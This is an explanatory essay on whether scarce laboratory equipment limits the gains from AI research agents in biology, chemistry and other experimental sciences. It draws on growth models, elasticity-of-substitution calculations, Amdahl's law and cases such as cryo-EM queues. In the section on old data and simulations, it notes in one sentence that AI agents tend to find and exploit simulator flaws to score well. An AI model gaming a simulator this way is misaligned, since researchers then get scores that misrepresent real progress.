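# Laboratory equipment as a limit on AI research labor in the experimental sciences

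## More researchers, the same laboratories

Experimental scientists read, choose questions, design experiments and interpret the results. To run the experiments, they also need instruments, rooms, reagents, time and sometimes animals or patients. AI systems can now do part of the thinking, and a company that wants more of it can run more copies. Laboratory equipment cannot be copied this way, so the supply of research thinking may grow many times over while laboratories grow slowly. Economists, AI researchers and laboratory scientists disagree about what the extra thinking would be worth in fields such as biology, chemistry and materials science.

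### One microscope, a hundred more scientists

A laboratory that works out the shapes of proteins might have twenty scientists and one high-end electron microscope. *Rational acquisition of laboratory equipment* (Sorzano and Carazo, 2026) gives realistic figures for such an instrument. It costs €7.5 million and runs for about 5,000 hours a year. Each user needs it for a full day at a time, so it can provide about 208 sessions a year. A typical user comes back roughly once every three months, so twenty scientists need around 80 sessions a year, well below the microscope's capacity.

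Now the laboratory gains AI agents that do as much reading, planning and analysis as a hundred more scientists. Much of the work speeds up immediately. The agents can go through the literature on a protein in minutes, write software to clean up the images, draft the paper and propose the next twenty proteins to study. According to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), even where physical experiments remain the slowest step, AI can compare earlier results with new hypotheses at a scale no single scientist could match, and so refine the next experiment.

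But someone still has to make and freeze the protein, and each sample still needs its day in the microscope. If the newcomers ask for microscope time as often as human scientists do, the laboratory would need about 480 sessions a year, and it has 208. Waits also grow faster than the number of users. In Sorzano and Carazo's model, one microscope serves 103 users with an average wait of two weeks, and at 121 users the wait is already about a month. These waits look too short for this laboratory, because they are for a microscope that runs day and night all year, which gives each of 103 users a turn every 103 days instead of every 90. At 208 sessions a year, 103 users would get two sessions each instead of four, and the average wait would be closer to three months.

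As Sorzano and Carazo point out, human scientists can analyze data, write and plan while they wait for equipment, so a week in the queue costs less than a week of salary. Agents that finish the analysis and writing in an afternoon spend most of the remaining time waiting. But an idle agent costs the laboratory no salary, and it can be given other work that doesn't need a microscope.

### Counting researchers and equipment

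An *AI researcher-equivalent* is the amount of AI work that does as much research thinking as one human scientist in the same period. Estimates of how many there could be usually start from computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the number of tokens (word fragments) a company can generate in a day by the number a model uses on a task that would take a researcher one workday. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a workday of research takes about 500,000, which gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the number of human researchers worldwide at roughly ten million.

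The figure of 20 million is based on every token OpenAI could generate and on the assumption that an expert-level AI system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Actual use is much lower. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Even that overstates the number of researcher-equivalents, because it measures running time, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

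*Research capital* means the durable physical things that research uses: instruments, laboratory buildings, specialized materials and shared facilities. *Capital intensity* is research capital, or yearly spending on it, per scientist. The microscope and the conversion of its room together cost €7.75 million, so the laboratory had almost €390,000 per scientist before the agents arrived. If the agents count as scientists, it now has about €65,000 per scientist.

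Whether that drop does any harm depends on how thinking and equipment combine. Two inputs are *complements* if having more of one makes the other more valuable. With 480 requests for 208 sessions, an extra day on the microscope is worth more than it was when some days stood empty, while an agent's 481st request adds very little. Inputs are *substitutes* if one can replace the other. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had produced more than 200 million predicted structures by the time MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, and for some purposes a prediction makes a microscope session unnecessary. Other purposes still require experiments, which give a finer picture of the small molecules that attach to a protein, and that detail matters a great deal for drugs. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution.

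### Five physical inputs

The hundred agents lack more than research capital. The physical side of an experiment has at least five components, and money affects each one differently.

The obvious limit is the instrument itself. Sorzano and Carazo put the cost of ten years of use at €12.15 million. The instrument's price is about three-fifths of that, and the rest pays for the room, maintenance, two full-time staff, supplies and computers. At 5,000 hours a year, this comes to about €243 an hour, or some €5,800 for a one-day session, while an hour of a Spanish researcher's time costs €16 to €50. Instruments also break down. *Practices for running a research-oriented shared cryo-EM facility* describes a facility with three electron microscopes and 164 active projects, where one cause of downtime was a broken spring in the sample loader.

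Space costs only €250,000 in this example because the institute already has a room to adapt. Consumables are the materials an experiment uses up. For the microscope, these are mainly the small grids that hold samples and the liquid nitrogen that keeps them cold, and they cost about €110,000 a year. A laboratory with money can usually get more consumables quickly, but there are exceptions. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, mention rare earth elements, which come from a highly concentrated supply chain exposed to politics.

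Some instruments are impractical for a single laboratory to own, so scientists apply for time at shared facilities and a panel decides who gets it. *CM01*, a 2019 description of the shared electron microscope at the European Synchrotron in Grenoble, reports about 600 eight-hour shifts a year for outside users. Most experiments took three days, and one day a week went to maintenance. The usual wait from proposal to experiment was already about two months, before AI agents could write proposals. At the Large Hadron Collider, an extreme case, no grant to a single laboratory adds capacity.

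Experiments also take time to run, which money often cannot shorten. A richer laboratory can buy a second microscope to shorten a queue, or grow ten cell cultures side by side, but it cannot make one culture grow ten times faster. A drug trial has to follow its patients until their illness gets better or worse. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a policy essay that is otherwise enthusiastic about AI in science, acknowledges that even automation "cannot rush nature's clock".

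### Three questions that get mixed up

People who argue about laboratory capacity often treat three questions as one: whether a field needs a given experiment, whether it could get more out of its existing equipment, and whether anyone could build more in time.

AI agents can avoid some laboratory experiments by mining old data or running simulations. Tomašev and colleagues see value in both but think neither is enough. Old data record what happened under past conditions, so they show correlations but not, without further assumptions, what would happen if someone intervened. Simulations allow intervention, but many are crude approximations, and AI agents are particularly good at finding a simulator's flaws and exploiting them to score well. Tomašev and colleagues would use both methods to discard weak ideas before anyone pays for a test. The savings will vary enormously between fields such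 as battery materials and human disease.

A laboratory that still has to run its experiments can get more out of its existing equipment. One way is to collect data faster. *High-speed high-resolution data collection on a 200 keV cryo-TEM* calls for routines that record at least 500 image sequences an hour on one class of electron microscope, so that each project needs less microscope time. Adequate staffing also helps. Sorzano and Carazo calculate that dropping one full-time employee from the high-end microscope saves only about 6 percent of its hourly cost, while poor operation and slow repairs can waste a far larger share of its hours. Laboratories can also choose their experiments more carefully. The laboratory with 208 sessions can use them for the best 208 of its 480 ideas, and an agent that ranks ideas well makes those sessions more valuable without adding to their number.

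Adding equipment can greatly shorten waits at a single laboratory. In Sorzano and Carazo's model, a second microscope for the 121 users cuts the wait from a month to 17 hours, if the machines run around the clock. Whether the second microscope is working in time depends on funding, the manufacturer, a suitable room and people trained to run it. A new particle collider would take years at best.

Evidence that simulation cannot replace a microscope does not show that a laboratory will stay short of microscope time, since better scheduling or a second machine might end the shortage. Even if a second machine would be enough for a hundred AI agents, it remains uncertain whether there will be a thousand by the time it arrives.

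### What AI research labor can do in late 2026

The example assumes that each of the hundred agents can do the full work of a researcher. Real agents come closest to that in mathematics and software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to its September 2026 announcement. That November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The record is weaker in laboratory science. On September 28, 2026, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) reported in *LabBench* that the best of five leading agents met only 40.8 percent of the study's criteria for choosing the next experiment.

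LabBench consists of 20 decisions from drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. The agent gets the records that existed at the time, chooses a next step, and earns points for matching the laboratory's actual decision. The laboratory's choice is not always the best one, so some of the lost points may reflect reasonable disagreement. Still, Reilly and colleagues found that the agents consistently interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This lack of judgment is easy to confuse with a shortage of equipment, because both make AI look less useful in a laboratory than in a mathematics department. But better models could fix it without new equipment.

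Part of the contrast comes from the need for physical experiments. A computer can check a formal proof, so a mathematical idea can be developed and tested on the same machine. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* noted in December 2025 that progress had been most visible in fields where people can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments. Everyday laboratory evidence is also messier than what reaches journals. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks, in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. It built the set around raw data because benchmarks made from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of ordinary work.

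Software research falls somewhere between the two, since its experiments need computers but no cells. In September, OpenAI named computing power as a limit on its own progress that may become more important as other obstacles disappear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also raises the possibility that the computing power used for experiments could be a strong complement to research labor. AI researchers therefore face something like the queue for a microscope, although chips can switch from one project to another within hours.

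### Three views

If AI agents do become full researcher-equivalents in laboratory science, there are three views on how much equipment would limit them. The first is that physical capacity would set the pace, so that easily generated ideas would, in the words of Tomašev and colleagues, "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". The second is that better thinking can substitute for much of the equipment. Andrew Beam of the start-up Lila Sciences took this position in the Scientific American article *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, calling most Nobel-level discoveries "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by throughput. The third is that equipment can grow along with AI labor. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that abundant thinking would make additional experiments so valuable that people would move into running them, with robots taking over later.

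## How growth models put equipment into research

All three views depend on how research thinking and equipment combine. Growth economists model this with an *idea production function*, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from researchers, research capital and existing knowledge. Some versions have no term for equipment, so a thousand times as many researchers produce a thousand times as many ideas. In other versions, a thousand times as many researchers using the same equipment produce about three times as many ideas as before.

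### Research with and without oscilloscopes

Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990) compare two such equations in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, a paper on trade. They wanted to know whether two similar economies would grow faster if they merged. In their models, an economy grows as research produces designs for new types of capital goods, such as machines.

In the *knowledge-driven specification*, only researchers and existing knowledge count:

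```
new designs per year = δ × H × A
```

The flow of new designs equals δ × H × A, where H is the human capital (skilled labor) in research, A is the number of existing designs, and δ is a constant for research productivity. The equation includes A because it stands for accumulated science, engineering and practical know-how. A patent stops competitors from building a machine, but any researcher can learn from its design without paying. Dividing the flow by A gives a growth rate of δ × H, so a fixed number of researchers keeps the stock of designs growing by the same percentage every year.

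This equation has no term for unskilled labor or physical capital. Under it, a structural biologist would be as productive without a microscope as with one.

The *lab-equipment specification* gives research the same mix of labor and capital goods as manufacturing:

```
new designs per year = B × H^α × L^β × [sum of x(i)^(1 − α − β)]
```

Here L is unskilled labor, and x(i) is the amount of capital good i that research uses. Rivera-Batiz and Romer give personal computers and oscilloscopes as examples of these goods. The sum runs over every type of capital good invented so far, and B is a scale constant. The exponents show how much each input matters. For example, 1 percent more human capital yields about α percent more designs.

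What drops out this time is knowledge. Familiarity with old designs does nothing to help a researcher find a new one. Old designs still help in an indirect way, because each one adds a type of equipment to the sum. If a laboratory uses the same amount of every type, the equation becomes

```
new designs per year = B × H^α × L^β × K^(1 − α − β) × A^(α + β)
```

where K is the total amount of equipment. With α + β at two-thirds, doubling the number of types while K stays the same raises the flow of designs by 59 percent. A laboratory with a microscope and a centrifuge gets more done than one with two microscopes.

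If AI multiplies H by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the flow of designs rises 1,000-fold in the knowledge-driven specification but 1,000^α-fold in the lab-equipment specification, or about 16-fold if α is 0.4. The second gain is smaller partly because AI that only thinks adds nothing to L, the people who prepare samples and wash glassware. If β is 0.3 and robots also multiply L by 1,000, the gain is about 126-fold, and it stays below 1,000-fold only because the amount of equipment has not changed.

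Rivera-Batiz and Romer wrote that each equation captures different features of the world and that "neither alone gives a complete description of R&D". They used both because relying on one would have misled them about trade. In the knowledge-driven model, trade in goods speeds up long-run growth only if ideas also flow between countries. In the lab-equipment model, trade in goods alone speeds up growth as much as fully merging the economies would, because foreign equipment is all that research needs from abroad.

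Rivera-Batiz and Romer also listed faults in both equations. Each makes the output of designs proportional to the resources that go into research, but the two economists expected doubled effort to yield less than double the output, largely because researchers duplicate one another's work and need coordinating. They also had doubts about H, since two people with high-school degrees are presumably not equal to one person with a doctorate. The same doubt applies to a count of AI researcher-equivalents.

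### Research without researchers

Textbooks usually simplify the lab-equipment specification by leaving out researchers. In *14.452 Economic Growth*, Acemoglu's (2016) MIT lecture slides, new designs equal a constant times Z, the amount of final goods spent on research. Final goods are the economy's ordinary output, which households also consume. According to the slides, research requires investment in equipment or laboratories and does not require scientists.

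Groth (2015), in *The lab-equipment model*, a chapter of lecture notes, explains that the model leaves labor out of the research equation to save notation. Suppose labor contributes 70 percent of the value of a unit of final goods and machines contribute 30 percent. If research combines labor and machines the same way manufacturing does, a laboratory will produce the same number of designs whether it receives that unit or the labor and machines that would have made it. A fuller model would include labor and machines in every sector and assume that all sectors combine them the same way, apart from differences in overall productivity. According to Groth, that model would be more intuitive but need more notation, and it would lead to the same conclusions.

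The textbook equation combines labor and machines into a single input, Z. This is harmless as long as laboratories use the two in their usual proportions, but AI would change those proportions. Because Z combines both, the equation cannot show what happens when labor grows a thousandfold and the machines stay the same.

Z is also a flow of spending, and in Groth's version every good is used up at once, so the economy has no lasting equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, object to both standard specifications for this reason. They argue that research output should depend on researchers and on the services of a stock of research capital, which is built up over years and ranges from office computers to the Large Hadron Collider.

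In the textbook version, research depends on goods, so a richer economy can buy more of it. The knowledge-driven version misses this. Acemoglu points out that when research depends on scarce scientists, growth cannot continue unless past discoveries keep making those scientists more productive. Those who think equipment can grow along with AI labor are making an assumption similar to the textbook version's.

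### Counting equipment as people

The lab-equipment specification also underlies the best-known evidence on research productivity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reported that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measured the number of researchers by dividing total research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, rather than by counting people. The result, which they call the *effective number of researchers*, is the number of such workers the money could have hired. For the wage, they used the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree.

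Laboratories also spend money on instruments and materials, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge. Their case for dividing by the wage anyway starts from the textbook equation, in which new ideas are proportional to the goods spent on research:

1. As technology improves, each further percent of improvement takes proportionally more ideas, and so proportionally more goods.
2. The economy's output per worker also grows in proportion to technology, provided that the ratio of capital to output stays steady.
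3. An economy that spends a constant share of its output on research therefore buys exactly enough extra goods to keep technology growing at a constant rate.
4. Wages grow with output per worker, so research spending divided by the wage stays constant too.

Bloom and colleagues found that a constant effective number of researchers does not produce constant percentage growth, as it should if ideas were no harder to find than before. In the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not risen.

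The argument implicitly assumes that each scientist has steadily more resources to work with. Clancy's OECD essay, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives an example. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes to salaries, the industry employs 500 actual scientists in both years. The other half buys each of them $20,000 worth of equipment and materials in 1950 and $80,000 worth in 2000, a fourfold increase that the constant number of effective researchers does not reflect.

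Cheap AI labor would break the link between wages and equipment. If AI cut the price of a year's research work from $80,000 to $80 in the example's year 2000, and the industry still split its $80 million evenly, half a million researcher-equivalents would share $40 million of equipment and materials, or $80 each. Dividing the industry's total spending by the new price gives a million effective researchers, while dividing it by the old human wage gives 1,000, the same as without AI. Neither result measures the industry's research input accurately, because the method works only when equipment per researcher grows in step with wages. The effective number of researchers is therefore reasonable for studying the twentieth century but poor for forecasting how AI will affect laboratories.

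### A formula with an adjustable elasticity

To study AI labor when equipment is scarce, economists need an equation that treats labor and equipment as separate inputs and lets the ease of substituting one for the other vary. They usually use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. From here on, K stands for all physical inputs to research, and L for all research labor, human or AI, skilled or not. Both equal 1 at today's levels, so L = 1,000 means a thousand times today's research labor.

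The formula comes from an assumption about trade-offs. A laboratory that gives up a little equipment can make up for it with extra labor, for example by planning experiments more carefully. The more labor it already has per unit of equipment, the more extra labor this takes:

```
labor needed to replace one unit of equipment = [a / (1 − a)] × (L / K)^(1/s)
```

The number s is the elasticity of substitution between labor and equipment. If the ratio of labor to equipment rises tenfold, replacing a unit of equipment takes about 3 times as much labor as before when s is 2, 10 times as much when s is 1, and 100 times as much when s is 0.5. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much equipment matters at the starting point.

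Suppose too that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that output starts at 1. Then only one formula fits:

```
output = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r),   where r = (s − 1) / s
```

The equations from the growth models are special cases or limits of the formula. Setting a to zero leaves only L, as in the knowledge-driven specification with existing knowledge held constant. At s = 1, r is zero and the formula would divide by zero, but Groth (2015), in *Lecture notes in macroeconomics*, proves that output approaches K^a × L^(1 − a) as s approaches 1. This is the lab-equipment specification with its two kinds of labor merged and the variety of equipment held constant. Groth also proves that output approaches the smaller of K and L as s falls toward zero. The microscope with 208 sessions a year is close to this case if every project needs four sessions and there is no substitute for them.

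"Output" here means effective research effort, and predicting discoveries from it requires further assumptions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts the formula inside a larger equation. The equation raises effort to a power of at most 1, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, and multiplies the result by a term for whether ideas get easier or harder to find. Bloom and colleagues tried a power of three-quarters as a check on their results. At that value, a thousandfold rise in effort produces only 178 times as many ideas, even if every new researcher is fully equipped. Disappointing returns to AI labor alone would therefore not prove that equipment was the cause.

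### The ceiling

When s is below 1, r is negative, and raising a large number to a negative power gives a small one. At s = 0.5, for example, r is −1, and L^r is simply 1/L. As L grows, the labor term in the formula shrinks toward zero, and only the equipment term is left:

```
output → [a × K^r]^(1/r) = K × a^(1/r)
```

If s is below 1 and K is fixed at 1, output cannot exceed a^(1/r), however much labor is added. This ceiling is 1/a at s = 0.5 and 1/a³ at s = 0.75, where r is −1/3. If s is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, but extra labor still brings diminishing returns whenever a is above zero and s is finite.

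If the laboratory doubles its equipment, K, the ceiling doubles. It also doubles if AI scheduling gets twice as many measurements out of each instrument. Growiec and colleagues' version of the formula has a separate productivity term for each input, and a more productive microscope enters it exactly as an additional microscope would.

Whitfill and Wu apply the formula to AI research, with computing power for experiments in place of laboratory equipment. They ask under what conditions AI systems could set off explosive growth on a fixed stock of computers by improving their own algorithms, which would let them run more copies of themselves. If s is above 1, this can happen as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If s is below 1, research effort is bounded, and explosive growth would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this is fairly implausible,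 because human researchers alone could then have set off the explosion.

### A thousand times the labor

The table gives output, starting from 1, when research labor grows 1,000-fold and physical inputs stay fixed. The value of a is 0.3 in one pair of columns and 0.03 in the other.

| How labor and equipment combine | Output, a = 0.3 | Ceiling, a = 0.3 | Output, a = 0.03 | Ceiling, a = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
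| Only labor counts | 1,000 | none | 1,000 | none |
| s = 1 | 126 | none | 813 | none |
| s = 0.75 | 20 | 37 | 488 | about 37,000 |
| s = 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 32 | 33 |

In the entry for s = 0.75 and a = 0.3, r is −1/3, so 1,000^r is 0.1. The bracket is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and raising it to the power −3 gives 19.7. Dropping the labor term gives the ceiling, which is 0.3 to the power −3, or 37, so a thousandfold increase in labor brings the laboratory a little over halfway there.

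In the a = 0.3 column, the thousandfold increase produces a gain of 126 times at s = 1 but only about 3 times at s = 0.5. Growiec and colleagues estimate s at 0.7 to 0.8 for American research as a whole, so 0.75 is a useful middle case.

The value of s matters much less when the increase in labor is small. The laboratory with twenty scientists and a hundred agents has six times its original labor. At a = 0.3, its output rises 3.5 times if s is 1, 3.1 times if s is 0.75 and 2.4 times if s is 0.5. If labor only doubles, the gains are 62, 60 and 54 percent. This makes s hard to estimate from history. If labor per unit of equipment has changed by only a small factor in the past, quite different values of s fit the record almost equally well, and their predictions diverge only at scales that no laboratory has reached. The formula also requires s to be the same at every scale, which nobody has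 tested for a thousandfold change. Whitfill and Wu count the constant-elasticity form among the simplifying assumptions that limit their results.

### Why equipment's share matters as much

If a laboratory spends its money sensibly, a is the *cost share* of physical inputs at the starting point, meaning the fraction of research spending that goes to equipment, space and materials. A laboratory with a = 0.3 spends 30 percent of its budget on them.

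Cutting the equipment share from 30 to 3 percent changes the table as much as a large change in s does. At s = 0.75, the gain from a thousandfold increase in labor rises from 20 times to 488 times, and at s = 0.5 it rises from about 3 times to 32. A laboratory that spends 3 percent on equipment with s = 0.5 has a harder time replacing equipment with thinking than one that spends 30 percent with s = 0.75, but it gains more, 32 times against 20. Two people can therefore agree on the elasticity and still disagree widely about AI's effect on science if one has mathematicians in mind and the other has structural biologists. Measured shares differ a great deal between fields.

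When s is below 1, equipment's share of the value of research grows as labor becomes abundant. In the laboratory with a = 0.3 and s = 0.75, the share rises from 30 percent to 81 percent after the thousandfold increase in labor. In the laboratory with a = 0.03, it rises from 3 percent to only 24 percent. The higher the share, the more new equipment raises output. After the increase in labor, doubling equipment would raise output by 73 percent in the first laboratory but by only 16 percent in the second. The second laboratory's ceiling of about 37,000 hardly matters in practice because its equipment share started so low. Its output is still below 500 and is limited mainly by labor.

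Economists know little about the share, even though much depends on it. Growiec and colleagues set it to one-third, roughly capital's usual share of income in the whole economy, because they found no reliable data for research. When they estimated it with their statistical model instead, they got about 0.42. At s = 0.75, raising the share from one-third to 0.42 lowers the ceiling from 27 to about 14.

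A small share of spending on physical inputs protects a laboratory from this limit only if thinking can partly replace equipment. At s = 0.1, which is close to no substitution, output can rise to at most 1.14 times its starting level when physical inputs take 30 percent of spending, and to at most 1.48 times when they take 3 percent. A reagent or an animal colony may account for a few percent of the budget, but if nothing can replace it, a thousand times as many researchers would raise output by less than half until the laboratory got more of it.

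## The view that physical capacity will limit AI-driven science

People who expect laboratories to set the pace of science usually accept that AI will become very good at research thinking. Tomašev and colleagues accept it in their September 2026 paper, which is mostly a plan for sharing out scarce scientific resources among AI agents. Their argument that a limit exists has four steps:

1. AI pushes the cost of producing one more hypothesis toward zero.
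2. Someone still has to test each hypothesis in the physical world, and many discoveries depend on a long chain of hypotheses, each with its own test.
3. Testing stays expensive and slow to expand unless somebody invests heavily in scientific infrastructure.
4. Extra hypotheses therefore pile up at the bench, and competition for instruments and materials gets worse.

Hypotheses that are easy to generate are not necessarily good, and Tomašev and colleagues agree that many AI ideas fail once someone tries to carry them out. Bad ideas make the backlog worse because each takes up as much bench time as a good one until testing shows that it fails.

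Their evidence for the second and third steps comes mainly from chemistry and medicine. Programs can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but a chemist has to make and measure each material to confirm it. In drug development, the cost of an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation, despite better software and faster screening. Clinical trials are a major reason for the rise. The trend is called Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) spelled backwards. By one estimate, an approved drug costs $2.6 billion.

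Google DeepMind makes a similar argument in its July 2026 essay, but uses an example that only partly supports it. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent for generating hypotheses. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the one his team had been working to prove but had not yet published. The agent's answer was still a guess, and it took the team's experiments to establish it. But Google DeepMind also thinks that having the idea at the start would have saved the team years, so much of the decade went into finding a hypothesis, which AI can now do in days.

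The essay's second case is a search for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to prove much. But if agents regularly choose this well, laboratories will get more from each test, and a backlog of untested ideas will matter less.

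### Delays that faster thinking leaves in place

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists what biomedical researchers wait for. In the laboratory, cells have to grow, samples have to arrive, and sequencing machines and shared facilities have queues. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases the mice must then grow old before they show anything useful. Other delays have little to do with laboratories. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from application, and researchers also wait for ethics approvals, legal agreements between universities, visas and peer review.

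Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time. Making those steps 100 times faster then shortens the project by less than 5 percent. This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

```
speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / S]
```

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, and S is how many times faster it gets. However large S becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f).

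The 5 percent is only an illustration, and Penadés's experience suggests a larger share in at least some projects. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy roughly guesses that AI can speed up 90 percent of the work in pure mathematics and 30 percent in commercial aviation. At those shares, even perfect AI would speed up mathematics at most tenfold and aviation only about 1.4 times.

Amdahl's law is the formula from the previous section with the elasticity of substitution, s, set at 0.5 and with shares of time in place of shares of spending. The law assumes that a project needs the same amount of laboratory work however good the thinking is. If better thinking made some experiments unnecessary, s would be higher. At 0.75, the ceiling would rise from 1.4 to 2.9 for aviation and from 10 to 1,000 for mathematics. Duraisamy allows for something like this when he says the shares could change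 once AI crosses some threshold.

Blekhman's list suggests that thinking is not the slow part of biomedical research, but it is weaker evidence that equipment is. A second microscope would not shorten a laboratory's year-long wait for a grant. He mostly proposes faster funding, approvals and peer review, along with more spending on shared facilities and technical staff.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They treat production as a large set of necessary tasks and combine them with the constant-elasticity formula, using one term for each task instead of the two for labor and equipment. They set s at 0.3, so output again has a ceiling. If every task but one becomes unlimited, total output equals the amount of the remaining task. They call such tasks *weak links* because the scarcest one limits total output.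 If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP today and AI did an unlimited amount of it, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

The effect over time depends on how quickly machines take over tasks from people. In the model, people improve at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, while machines improve much faster. Once machines take over a task, productivity at that task grows at their pace. Automation also produces more ideas, which lead to further automation, so growth accelerates.

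Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures for the United States. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and the average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, growth speeds up so fast that income in the model becomes infinite before 2060.

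These figures are preliminary. In updated simulations from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), growth in the faster scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. The growth explosion still takes decades, because it cannot happen until machines take over nearly all the remaining human tasks.

### Moving the scarce link into the laboratory

The scarce "weak link" in Jones and Tonetti's model is human labor, so the model does not show that equipment will hold back AI. Equipment becomes plentiful in the model because the economy invests a fifth of its income in new capital every year. Research also uses ordinary output, as in the lab-equipment specification, so the economy buys more microscopes as it grows.

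Jones even gives deciding "what hypothesis to test" as an example of a task people must still do, whereas Tomašev and colleagues expect hypotheses to become almost free. In both arguments, one scarce input limits the others, but the two nearly reverse which input is scarce.

To turn the model into an argument about laboratory equipment, one has to assume that:

- AI takes over choosing and interpreting experiments as well as proposing them, so that human judgment stops being the weak link.
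- Other research tasks are poor replacements for physical tests. The value of 0.3 describes tasks across the economy, and Jones and Tonetti did not estimate it for laboratories.
- Laboratory capacity grows slowly, as human skill does in the model, even when people are willing to pay for more.

Economists who agree that bottlenecks matter disagree about the second assumption. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split research into forming questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They warn that a bottleneck at any stage can lower scientific productivity. But their equation multiplies the productivity terms for each stage together, so slow testing reduces output without capping it. Doubling the productivity of idea generation doubles the total even if testing never improves.

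The third assumption is hard to defend for an instrument that a manufacturer sells. It is more plausible for patients, growing seasons, and the work that technicians do by hand, such as preparing samples. This manual work is human labor, so the model applies to it without adaptation, and it will be a weak link in exactly Jones and Tonetti's sense until robots can do it.

One critic, Bayesian Investor, predicts in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that general-purpose robots will work as well as a typical person by about the end of the decade, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The remaining limits would then be physical, such as energy. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Timothy Taylor likewise notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If the robots arrive on that schedule, the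 original weak-links model will explain little about laboratories, and the pace of research will depend mainly on how fast people can build them.

### A fixed limit or a high price

When Tomašev and colleagues call the cost of physical testing "inelastic", they mean that the supply of testing capacity grows little when people are willing to pay for more. This is different from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily better thinking can replace testing. Physical capacity is a lasting limit only if both elasticities are low, because more machines can end a shortage even when better thinking cannot.

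Their claim about supply holds only "in the absence of major investments in scientific infrastructure", so it predicts a shortage under present spending. As Jones notes, weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, which gives somebody a reason to pay for more capacity.

Spending has greatly increased testing capacity before. Tomašev and colleagues themselves point out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. Blekhman describes a more recent example, a San Francisco start-up called Capable, which says its laboratory can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six parts involves AI drug design. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman rightly takes this as proof that the bottleneck lies in the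 laboratory, but it also proves that a company can pay to shorten the wait. Capable's 24-hour process yields early data on cells and mice, but no data on diseases that take months to develop.

In its recommendations, Google DeepMind treats laboratory capacity as something governments can buy. It wants public institutes to rent out bench space and instrument time to people testing AI-generated hypotheses, and governments to build automated laboratories that many users share. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of such facilities. That amount would buy fewer than ten of the high-end microscopes described in the first section and run them for ten years, so public investment to date is tiny compared with a thousandfold increase in research thinking.

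The argument for a physical limit is therefore strongest for the years after AI labor has grown but before laboratories have caught up. How long that period lasts depends partly on budgets and partly on inputs that more funding cannot increase.

### Differences between fields

Tomašev and colleagues say that the constraint varies by field and that new technology may partly remove it. They expect progress to be very uneven, with faster gains in fields where a computer can check the results. Even there, AI needs expensive inputs. They describe the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as fairly capital-intensive, because it took many agents running on the most advanced models. Mathematicians also have to read what AI produces, and Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, warns of "proof indigestion" if results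 arrive faster than people can review them.

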